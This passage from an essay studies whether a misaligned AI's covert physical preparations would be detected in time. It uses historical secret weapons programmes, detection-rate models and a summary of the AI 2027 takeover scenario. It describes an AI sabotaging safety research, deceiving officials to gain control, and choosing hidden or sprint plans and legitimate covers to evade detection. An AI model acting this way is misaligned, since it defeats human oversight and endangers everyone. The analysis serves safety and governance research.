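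The model's results depend almost entirely on when hiding overtakes detection. For most of the time before that point, detection is close to certain. Soon afterwards it falls to about 10 percent, the minimum that Allison and Herzog assume. With 0.05 attempts per year, each year after that point therefore adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 expected undetected programmes. Multiplying this by the number of years left in the decade nearly reproduces their results for a constant rate of attempts. With transformative AI and normal upgrades, for example, 8.9 years × 0.045 gives 0.40 expected programmes, matching their figure, and means a 33 percent chance of at least one.

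The starting scores can matter a lot. If detection started at 60 instead of 50, hiding would overtake it two years later in the slowest scenario, and the chance of an undetected programme would fall from 16 percent to about 7 percent. The moonshot's 0.3 percent also depends on stopping at ten years, since hiding would overtake detection a few months later. The evidence for the rate of attempts includes the number of secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody discovered.

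Allison and Herzog say the purpose of their model is "not to predict the future", and they exclude an autonomous superintelligence from its scope. The model cannot be used to calculate a warning time because it doesn't include the length of a project or the time people need to respond, so it counts catching a programme on its last day as a success. It still gives a reason to doubt that a detection rate estimated from past cases will hold for the next decade.

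### How much computing power a state could hide

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made one of the few numerical estimates of what a determined actor could hide in the AI industry. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence and check each other's data centres. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

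The agreement would be of little use if either country could secretly keep a large share of its chips. The project estimated, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its own part well. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 percent hidden.

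The hidden share is small because AI chips are unusually easy to trace. Only a few companies design them, and only a few factories make them. Most end up in large data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through sales records. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

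Hiding also slows the project. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a state with only the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Over ten years, even a 1 percent chance of detection each month gives a 68 percent chance of a warning at least six months before the project ends. A commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objected that researchers might discover a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. Another replied that the plan also tries to slow progress in algorithms. If such a discovery happened anyway, it would shorten the project without adding any purchases that someone could notice.

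Chip smuggling offers a partial check on the estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, less than half of the median. These smugglers were evading ordinary export controls, which are much less strict than the tracking that the AI Futures Project proposes.

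Much of the public evidence also appears late. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that traders had diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. By then the chips had been delivered. But evidence of a past delivery can still reveal a project at an early stage if the buyer needs several more years to use what it bought.

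The estimate is an imperfect guide to an AI's physical preparations. Advanced chips come from a few factories and leave sales records, while thousands of suppliers sell ordinary pumps, reagents and machine tools. Investigators can compare the number of chips they find with the number made, but nobody has a comparable total for the equipment that could go into a small laboratory. The estimate also does not give a value for λ, because it describes how much a state could hide, not how likely people would be to find it each month.

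A state can refuse entry to inspectors and order its officials to keep silent, whereas an AI working without a government's help would have to hide from both local and foreign authorities. But an AI might not have to divert any chips, because it could already be running in an authorised data centre. Larsen (2026) also writes in *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

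### When the assumptions fail

A real project would be easier to notice in some months than in others. Suppose the 24-month project has 18 months of quiet planning, with λ at 1 percent a month, followed by six months of buying and building, with λ at 17 percent. The average is still 5 percent a month, and the chance that somebody notices before the end is still 70 percent. But the chance of noticing in time falls from 59 percent to 16 percent, because the visible work starts just as the last useful month ends. If the six visible months came first, the chance of noticing in time would be 68 percent. When λ varies, the formula uses the sum of the monthly rates up to the last useful month, so using an average over the whole project can give a badly wrong result.

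Uncertainty about λ usually lowers the chance of timely detection too. If λ is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent a month, its average is again 5 percent. The chance of detecting the original project in time is then 16 percent at the lower rate and 80 percent at the higher one, which average to 48 percent. Raising λ from 5 to 9 percent adds less to the chance of detection than lowering it to 1 percent takes away, because once a project has been detected, further chances to detect it don't help.

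Counting the different kinds of trace can also create false confidence. Suppose customs officers, bankers, electricity companies, suppliers and former colleagues each have a 1 percent chance per month of recognising the project. If they judge independently, the combined λ is 5 percent and the chance of detection in time is 59 percent. If a single false explanation would satisfy all of them, the chance is 16 percent, the same as for one group. Dependence can also help investigators. A bank clerk who reports a strange payment may prompt them to examine the same customer's deliveries and power use, and λ would then rise sharply.

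The formula also takes the duration and λ as given, but an AI could choose between plans. A good average chance of detection across ten possible plans offers little protection if the AI can find the one that nobody is watching. The IAEA deals with a similar problem by analysing the routes a state could take to a bomb, without judging whether the state intends to take any of them. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) explains that IAEA safeguards are supposed to cover every plausible route, including those that use secret facilities. Inspectors can attempt this because every route to a nuclear weapon depends on a few special materials. Nobody has a comparable list for everything a misaligned AI might do.

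Whether an AI does better with a quiet plan or a faster, more conspicuous one depends on how quickly governments can respond. Allison and Herzog distinguish states that "hide", keeping a programme secret for as long as possible, from those that "sprint", racing to finish before anyone can stop them. Suppose an AI can choose between a quiet plan that takes 60 months with λ at 1 percent and a conspicuous one that takes 8 months with λ at 20 percent. If governments need six months to respond, they have a 42 percent chance of detecting the quiet plan in time and a 33 percent chance of detecting the conspicuous one, so the AI does better to sprint. If they need only two months, the chances are 44 percent for the quiet plan and 70 percent for the conspicuous one, so the AI does better to hide.

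## How long secret weapons programmes have stayed hidden

There is no record of an AI's preparations from which to estimate a detection rate. The closest evidence comes from governments that tried to develop nuclear weapons in secret. Their projects took years and needed large buildings and rare materials, and their enemies were looking for them.

| Programme | Size | Began | Who recognised it, and when | What gave it away | Time left |
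|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 130,000 people, $2 billion | 1942, after earlier research | Soviet intelligence from 1941, the public in August 1945 | Spies | About four years for Soviet intelligence, none for the public |
| Iraq's enrichment effort | About 27,000 people, $5–10 billion | 1982 | UN inspectors in mid-1991 | A defector, then inspections after a war | 18 to 30 months |
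| Syria's reactor | One reactor | 2001 | Israeli and American intelligence in spring 2007 | Photographs from inside the building | About five months, plus a few weeks or months of testing |
| Iran's Natanz plant | Space for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2000 | American intelligence by mid-2002, the public that August | Satellite images, purchasing records and probably an informant | About a year for a pilot plant, several years for the main one |
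| Iran's Fordow plant | Space for about 3,000 centrifuges | 2002–2004 | American, British and French intelligence, with high confidence only in 2009 | Secret intelligence | At least a few months |

For Syria and Iran, the last column gives the time until the plant could start operating, and for Iraq the time until it would have had enough uranium for one bomb. Building a weapon would have taken longer in each case.

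### The Manhattan Project

The United States hid the Manhattan Project from most of its own citizens but not from the Soviet Union. The project employed about 130,000 people, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. *Secrecy Unveiled*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, puts the cost at $2 billion and describes how the news from Hiroshima stunned the world. Steven Shapin, a historian of science, explains that the Army vetted people, fenced off sites, censored communications and told workers only what they needed for their jobs, so thousands never learned what they were making. In June 1943 the government's chief censor also asked editors not to mention atomic energy, according to the museum's *Media Censorship*.

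Information about the Manhattan Project still got out. According to an official history quoted in Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Were Leaked*, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaks from September 1943 onwards. In March 1944 a Cleveland Press reporter back from a holiday in New Mexico published an article about a "mystery city" called Los Alamos. He estimated its population, named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its scientific head and mentioned reports of huge explosions. He also repeated a rumour that Oppenheimer was working on a beam that would stop the engines of German planes. In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) notes that Germany and Japan do not seem to have done much with the article, if they saw it at all. He thinks the project stayed secret partly through luck.

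Soviet intelligence learned of British and American plans for a bomb shortly after June 1941, before the Manhattan Project formally existed, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies later passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured the Soviets that the design was not American disinformation. One of the most important spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, escaped discovery until 1949.

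Soviet spies had already reported the effort to build an atomic bomb when Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that physics papers were missing from the journals. He sent a sketch of a bomb and pages of calculations to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet programme, but received no reply. He then wrote to Stalin, though it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The papers were missing because of secrecy. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account of the project, describes how physicists began trying to hold back papers on fission in 1939 and the following year set up a committee to control publication.

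The Soviet Union had about four years' notice of the first atomic bomb. It could not stop the project and used the information to build its own bomb.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq came much closer to keeping its programme secret from everyone. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq decided to enrich uranium in secret, and work began the next year. The programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who later uncovered it. Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, a research site that the IAEA was inspecting at the time. The IAEA's job there was to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. It could have requested a special inspection to look at something else, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had given it a reason to in Iraq.

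Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The Manhattan Project had used the method, but foreign experts did not expect anyone to try it again. Davis and Kay call this a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Export controls also did not cover the necessary equipment. Iraq passed over another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because it expected the purchases to attract attention. An AI could likewise choose a plan that is less likely to attract attention.

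Even the Gulf War did not immediately reveal what Iraq was doing. Allied planners thought a large complex at Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American plane diverted from another mission hit its biggest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The Allies then destroyed the complex from the air, still without knowing what it was for. In May 1991, during the first UN inspection after the war, a defector who said he was an engineer on the project described it to outsiders. The following month, inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying away equipment, including parts of the magnets.

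Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough uranium for a bomb. Eighteen months looks too short. Tarmiya had room for 70 separators, which could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Only 8 were running when the war began, and workers were installing about one a month. At that pace, even if every machine had performed as designed, the plant would have produced roughly 12 to 25 kilograms in 30 months. The machines were performing well below their design level, so Iraq might have needed longer.

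That would have left time to intervene if anyone had known. But foreign governments discovered the programme after nine years only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Without the war, the programme might have continued undetected until Iraq had a bomb.

### Syria's reactor

American intelligence suspected Syria for years before it knew what Syria was building, according to the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Officials had information from 2001 about contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians. By 2003 they judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, and in 2005 they received indications of a project in eastern Syria. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates, but its purpose was unclear. Syria had disguised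 the building's shape with thin walls and a false roof, and analysts saw no massive cooling, ventilation or electrical systems outside.

In spring 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken in and around the building during its construction. These showed parts of a reactor, and analysts confirmed the location by matching the building's doors and windows to the satellite images. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* reports that Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, revealed the reactor at a White House meeting in April. Israel bombed it about five months later, on 6 September, when American officials thought it was weeks or months from starting up.

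The warning time before the reactor started was only slightly longer than the response time. To build a weapon, Syria would still have needed to run the reactor and extract plutonium, and the Americans had found no plant for extracting it. But bombing the reactor once it was running could have released radioactive material, so Israel had reason to act earlier. The Americans were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had only "low" confidence that it was for weapons, because they had not found the rest of a weapons programme. If Israel had waited for that evidence, it might have lost the chance to bomb the reactor safely.

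### Natanz and Fordow

Iran is thought to have started building its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2000 (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). An Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002 (NDU Press, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, 2012). A representative of the group claimed that Iran had disguised the plant as a project to combat desertification (Wisconsin Project, *Iran Nuclear Update 2003*, 2003).

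Many people therefore believe that the exiles discovered Natanz, but the better evidence suggests that American intelligence found it first. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis argues this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), and says that someone leaked the information to the exiles. He cites officials who said in December 2002 that analysts had been studying satellite images and purchasing records for about a year, and had given the IAEA the site's coordinates about six months earlier. He also cites a book that says the United States had recruited a member of A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. Reuters reported that the IAEA did not know about the site when the exiles spoke, but the IAEA's own director confirmed the six-month figure. The exiles also wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel, which supports Lewis's account.

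When the IAEA's director visited Natanz in February 2003, a pilot plant was nearly ready and a much larger one was under construction. Iran kept building, but inspectors could now watch the site. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials explained that this scrutiny made Natanz a poor place to produce uranium for weapons. They expected Iran to build a second secret plant, so they looked for one and found it at Fordow, inside a military base near Qom.

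American, British and French intelligence then watched Fordow for several years without telling the public, because they wanted to be sure of its purpose. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that they reached high confidence only in 2009. After learning that they knew about the plant, Iran disclosed it to the IAEA on 21 September. The three governments announced their findings four days later, saying Fordow was too small to make fuel for power stations but the right size to produce enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Iran replied that it needed a backup in case someone attacked its other facilities. The officials put the plant at least a few months from operation, and the inspectors who visited a month later found construction at an advanced stage, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009).

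In Syria and at Fordow, years passed between the first suspicion and a confident judgement. Governments willing to act on weaker evidence would have had much more warning time, but would also have acted on more false alarms.

### What inspectors missed

The IAEA was not the first to find any of these sites. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the performance of nuclear inspections to judge whether governments could enforce agreements on AI. Seven countries tried to acquire nuclear weapons while the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound them not to: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

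Baker also found that every programme with secret facilities was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. This is encouraging, but North Korea shows that discovery can achieve little. Inspectors found through measurements that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Diplomacy failed, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty and built nuclear weapons several years later.

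Inspectors did much better at the task governments had given them, watching declared plants. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the standard inspection agreement. Governments that wanted to cheat built new facilities elsewhere. The treaty's negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find such places, and that most countries could not build a complete nuclear industry in secret. They also thought governments would not accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

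The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led the IAEA to start using powers it already had, such as asking for the designs of new plants earlier and taking environmental samples. It also became willing to use governments' intelligence, which its earlier directors had refused to do, according to Davis and Kay. From the late 1990s, countries could also accept the Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more of their nuclear industry, including centrifuge workshops, and allows inspectors to take samples almost anywhere in the country.

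Governments also began to accept a rule requiring them to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. The old rule had let them wait until six months before nuclear material arrived. The earlier deadline makes it harder for a government to claim that it was going to declare a hidden plant later, though it does not reveal the plant. Iran made this claim about Fordow after announcing in 2007 that it had returned to the old rule. The IAEA's legal adviser said that Iran could not change the rule alone, and American officials said that construction had started before the announcement.

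Baker knows of no country that built a secret plant for nuclear material while the Additional Protocol applied to it, although few countries have tested the protocol. Fordow may offer a little more evidence. Iran followed the protocol voluntarily from late 2003 until early 2006. Iran Watch reports that construction began between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006, so the pause roughly matches the period of wider inspections, though Iran may have stopped for other reasons. Baker concludes that even under the protocol, the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

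### What the record leaves out

Iraq's programme ran for about nine years before outsiders recognised it, Syria's for six, Natanz for two and Fordow for roughly six. That makes four discoveries in 23 years of hidden work, or a detection rate of about 1.45 percent a month. At that rate, people who needed six months to respond would have a 23 percent chance of detecting a 24-month project in time.

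The estimate is very rough, and it is probably too high because it leaves out any programme that nobody discovered. Suppose that every secret programme lasts five years and has a 1 percent chance of being discovered each month. Outsiders would discover about 45 percent of them, after an average of 27 months. A historian who knew only about the discovered programmes would infer a detection rate of 1 in 27, or 3.7 percent a month, almost four times the true figure.

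Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear programmes remain unknown. Countries often want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, which a completely secret bomb cannot provide. New leaders or changed circumstances can also lead a government to reveal an old programme, as happened to varying degrees in Brazil, Libya and South Africa. But South Africa built and dismantled its six bombs before admitting they existed. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1991, so it is not an exception to Baker's finding about treaty members.

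Neither reason applies well to an AI. It would gain no prestige from announcing its preparations, and it would have little use for deterrence until it was strong enough to make threats. No new government would open old archives either, although the AI's developers might later find evidence in their own records.

The record could also make secrets seem to last longer than they usually do, because intelligence agencies may stop some projects early and never publish the details. Lewis, for example, thinks American knowledge of Khan's network helps explain how the Clinton administration cut off foreign help for an Iranian uranium plant. When an agency prevents a secret factory by blocking one sale, it leaves historians little evidence, and nobody knows how many such cases there are. After Fordow, the IAEA was especially concerned that Iran might have similar undisclosed sites, according to the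 Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10*.

### How an AI would differ from a state

A state can use its police and army to protect a secret. Iraq surrounded Tarmiya with a military exclusion zone. Its guards fired on inspectors who photographed the convoy. Later that year, Iraqi forces detained a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found records of the weapons programme. A state can also claim that its secrecy is ordinary military secrecy. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, said that the bombed building was "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

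A misaligned AI working on its own would have none of this protection. If it rented a warehouse, the landlord could visit, a safety inspector could ask questions, and the police could enter with a warrant. The AI could not order newspapers to keep quiet or legally imprison an employee who talked. It would be much safer from discovery inside an organisation that had the right to keep secrets, such as a military laboratory, as long as the people in charge did not realise what it was doing.

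On the other hand, an AI might need far fewer people, and most of the decisive evidence in these cases came from human sources. Spies reported on the Manhattan Project, a defector described Iraq's separators, and someone photographed the inside of Syria's reactor. Satellites helped to find Natanz, but they could not identify the Syrian building without the photographs. An AI that did its own planning and design would involve fewer people who might defect. Allison and Herzog expect AI to replace some of the specialists that even a state programme needs. If it did, intelligence agencies would lose some of their best sources.

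An AI would gain less from this the more outsiders it still had to involve, since any of them could leak. Its developers might also be able to read its messages and records of past work, and few intelligence agencies have had such access to a foreign leader's thinking. But the access would help only if the records were complete and someone understood them.

States that seek nuclear weapons usually have enemies who already suspect them. The United States noticed Syria's project partly because it was watching North Korean nuclear officials, and it found Iran's plant at Fordow because it expected Iran to build another one. An AI would start without such enemies, but one discovery could quickly make governments suspicious, as the discovery of Iraq's programme did. Every government would then have reason to look, and an AI that threatened all of them could not count on the kind of help Syria got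 from North Korea.

Nuclear programmes are easier to find than many others because they depend on materials that are rare and emit radiation, as Baker notes. But Allison and Herzog point out that the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories and is much harder to see. The nuclear record is weak evidence of how likely people would be to notice a plan that needed no rare, radioactive materials. Two closer precedents for such a plan are the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union hid in civilian institutes and the nerve gas that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made without a state's protection.

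The nuclear programmes also took long enough for their opponents to make mistakes and correct them. American analysts could misunderstand the Syrian building for a year or more and still identify it before the reactor started. Natanz took about two years to discover, the shortest time among the four cases used to estimate the detection rate. An AI that needed only one laboratory and a few rounds of tests might finish before investigators had worked out whether their first suspicion was right.

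## Preparations hidden inside legitimate work

A project can leave many traces and still stay secret if people think they already know what the traces mean. Some goods are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. The same steel tank can grow a vaccine or a biological weapon, and the same chemicals can be used to make pesticides or nerve gas. A cover activity is legitimate work that explains away the traces of a hidden preparation. It is most convincing when the work is real, because visitors then find genuine products and customers, and staff who believe what they are saying.

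Hiding preparations inside legitimate work leaves them just as visible but makes people less likely to recognise them, which lowers λ in the formula for warning time. Two governments and a cult hid weapons programmes this way in the late twentieth century, and each kept its secret for at least four years.

### Biopreparat

In 1971 the Soviet leadership secretly ordered a programme to improve biological weapons through genetic engineering. The order also created Biopreparat, which became the programme's civilian branch (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). A second order, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Soviet biology had fallen behind, so new institutes with modern equipment had a believable purpose. Biopreparat also did real medical work.

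Outsiders got one strong hint in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The outbreak also pointed to a military site, not to Biopreparat's institutes.

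The cover lasted about 15 years. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the program was ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated.

Even then the Soviet government kept denying the programme. Britain and the United States protested in May 1990, but in August the Soviet foreign minister still told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Western experts visited for the first time in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they had arrived. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme in 1992.

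Internal memos that Hoffman published show that Soviet officials also misled their colleagues, including President Mikhail Gorbachev. An official who denied the programme might therefore have believed what he said. Similarly, a company could sincerely but wrongly vouch for a laboratory that its AI was running.

### Al Hakam

Iraq built Al Hakam, its main biological weapons factory, in the desert west of Baghdad between March and December 1988. *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a summary by UNMOVIC, the second of two UN commissions that inspected the country, says that no foreign company worked on the site and that other Iraqi organisations placed its orders. Foreign suppliers could not get export licences for the large equipment Iraq wanted, so Iraq took equipment from a veterinary laboratory and a civilian protein plant. The countries that bombed Iraq in 1991 did not attack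 Al Hakam because they did not know what it was.

After the war, Iraq declared Al Hakam to the UN as a civilian plant that made a bacterial insecticide and a protein supplement for chicken feed. The Middle East Policy Council notes that the products Iraq showed the inspectors as proof were professionally made.

The inspectors who first visited Al Hakam in September 1991 had good reasons for suspicion. Anti-aircraft units surrounded the plant, some of its buildings resembled bunkers, the builders had worked in a great hurry and the business case was weak. But the inspectors' samples tested negative, and they assumed that nobody would grow dangerous organisms in a plant with so few safety features, although Iraq had been willing to take that risk. In 1994 an internal inspection report concluded that the plant could not be used to make biological weapons, according to CBW Events.

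The breakthrough came when inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought far more growth medium, the material in which laboratories grow microorganisms, than its claimed medical use required, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*. The paper adds that Iraq tried to explain the purchases with forged documents. In July 1995 Iraq admitted what the Al Hakam plant had made, nearly four years after the first inspection and seven years after construction began. Workers demolished the plant in 1996 under UN supervision.

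The delay was partly because the inspectors arrived after Iraq had stopped the work and cleaned up the evidence. Finding traces of past work is harder than catching production in progress.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had controlled the weapons programme, defected. Iraq then admitted using two more civilian sites, including a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah that a foreign company had built for genuine veterinary work. In 1990 Iraq had suspended vaccine production there and used the plant for weapons. Inspectors had visited Al Dawrah since 1991 and realised that it could make biological weapons, but they judged it legitimate because its original design had not changed. It had no suspicious feature comparable to the bunkers at Al Hakam.

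### Aum Shinrikyo's companies

Aum Shinrikyo had legal status as a religion and ran real businesses, though no state backed it. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) reports that the group assembled computers from imported parts, sold them in central Tokyo and ran a chain of restaurants. The Los Angeles Times' *Police at First Overlooked Obvious Clues* (2001) reports that the group bought chemicals through shell companies. Its nerve gas plant near Mount Fuji was in a building that it presented as a shrine to the Hindu god Shiva, and much of the plant's equipment came from ordinary suppliers.

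In the summer of 1993, people living near the cult's Tokyo headquarters made 41 complaints about foul smells on one day and 118 the next. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* describes how health officials asked to look inside and cult members refused. The officials took air samples outside and found no obvious danger beyond the smell. The cult had been trying to spread anthrax from the building, though no one is known to have fallen ill.

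Many people regarded Aum as an unpleasant religion, and it was quick to sue its critics. Schreiber (2026), a journalist in Tokyo, counts more than 60 lawsuits in the 18 months after it gained legal status as a religion in 1989. Takashi Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025) that when he took charge of criminal affairs at Japan's National Police Agency in September 1993, the police did not yet recognise the group as dangerous.

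In June 1994 the cult released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. Local police treated a resident as their main suspect. By early August they knew that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin, according to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's 2025 book. In October detectives collected soil near the cult's buildings, and on 16 November a police laboratory confirmed traces of sarin in it.

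Aum had set up its first toxin laboratory by 1990, more than four years before the police had physical evidence. Some people still looked for an innocent explanation after a newspaper published the finding in January 1995. Schreiber quotes an article from that spring about a rumour among journalists that local villagers had made the sarin to frame the cult.

After the cult's cover failed, the police spent four months deciding how to respond. They planned a raid for 22 March, but the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway two days before it. The attack killed 14 people, counting a victim who died in 2020, and sickened more than 6,000, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

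### Why most alarms are false

The clues in these cases look stronger in hindsight than they did at the time, because investigators also had clues that led nowhere. Governments gave UN inspectors the names of Iraqi sites they suspected of biological weapons work. The sites inspected because of these tips did not include Al Hakam, and UNMOVIC reports that none of them had been part of the programme.

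When hostile projects are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one project in 100,000 is hostile, and a test flags 90 percent of hostile projects and 1 percent of innocent ones. Among 10 million projects, 100 are hostile, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags about 100,000 innocent projects, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. The table shows the results if investigators pursue only projects that fail every test, each test is as accurate as the first, and the tests' errors are independent.

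| Number of tests | Hostile projects still flagged, out of 100 | Innocent projects still flagged, out of about 10 million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Two | 81 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| Three | 73 | 10 | 7 in 8 |

Three tests make an alarm fairly trustworthy, but they also let 27 of the 100 hostile projects go.

The tests would rarely be independent in practice. A vaccine maker whose purchases look suspicious may also employ staff whose skills look suspicious. If half the innocent projects that failed the first test also failed the second, only about one alarm in 620 would be real. A good cover can cause the opposite mistake by getting a hostile project through a test that would normally catch it. If thorough cleaning meant sampling caught only 30 percent of hostile sites, requiring a positive sample would cut the number of hostile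 projects caught from 90 to 27. At Al Hakam, a single outside laboratory analysed the first samples, and UNMOVIC later recommended using more than one.

Inspections can serve as the second test, but visiting all 100,000 flagged projects would take more than 33 years at the IAEA's 2025 pace of nearly 3,000 field verifications a year. If investigators first checked each project's records and visited only the 1,081 that still looked suspicious, they could finish the visits in less than five months.

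Making projects declare their purpose also reduces false alarms. Investigators can then compare a hospital's order with its number of patients rather than with all other buyers' orders. If this comparison cut the share of innocent projects flagged from 1 percent to 0.01 percent and still caught 90 percent of hostile ones, about one alarm in 12 would be real.

A false declaration can also be useful, because it gives inspectors something specific to check. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* reports that Richard Spertzel, who led the UN's biological inspectors, noticed that Al Hakam's tanks were at most a twentieth of the size commercial protein producers normally use. UN reports quoted by FAS also mention design features that an animal-feed plant would not need. Inspectors have to know how animal feed is made to notice such things, and UNMOVIC concluded that inspection teams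 needed experts in the claimed civilian business as well as in weapons.

### When people ask an AI to do the work

Iraq and Aum had to hide what was happening inside their buildings. If people asked an AI to run laboratories, factories and robots, it would only have to hide the purpose of the work. Its owners would approve the orders and pay for the deliveries. This is probably the most serious objection to the idea that physical preparations would alert people to the danger, because it applies however slow and visible the preparations are.

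*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this might happen. In the "race" ending, one of two, people willingly hand over physical power. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to develop better AI and is two months ahead of a Chinese rival. In September 2027 its researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research, but each sign has another possible explanation and the detectors are prone to false positives. A leaked memo about the problem infuriates the public, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals.

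Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving excellent advice. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones with few regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and well-paid people build factories following the AI's instructions. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries replace their AIs with a joint system that is supposed to serve both, but it inherits the goals of the misaligned AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

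Because of physical bottlenecks, the AI in this story still needs about two years of construction, even during an industrial explosion. But the construction gives no warning, because people regard the factories as their own. By late 2029 everyone knows that the machines could overpower humanity, and each week without an attack makes people trust them more. The useful warning comes in autumn 2027, from tests of the AI itself, before any of the factories exist. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance for humans to keep control in December 2027.

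False alarms also help the AI. People in the story remember earlier predictions of AI-assisted biological attacks and stock market crashes that never came true, so they dismiss the remaining critics.

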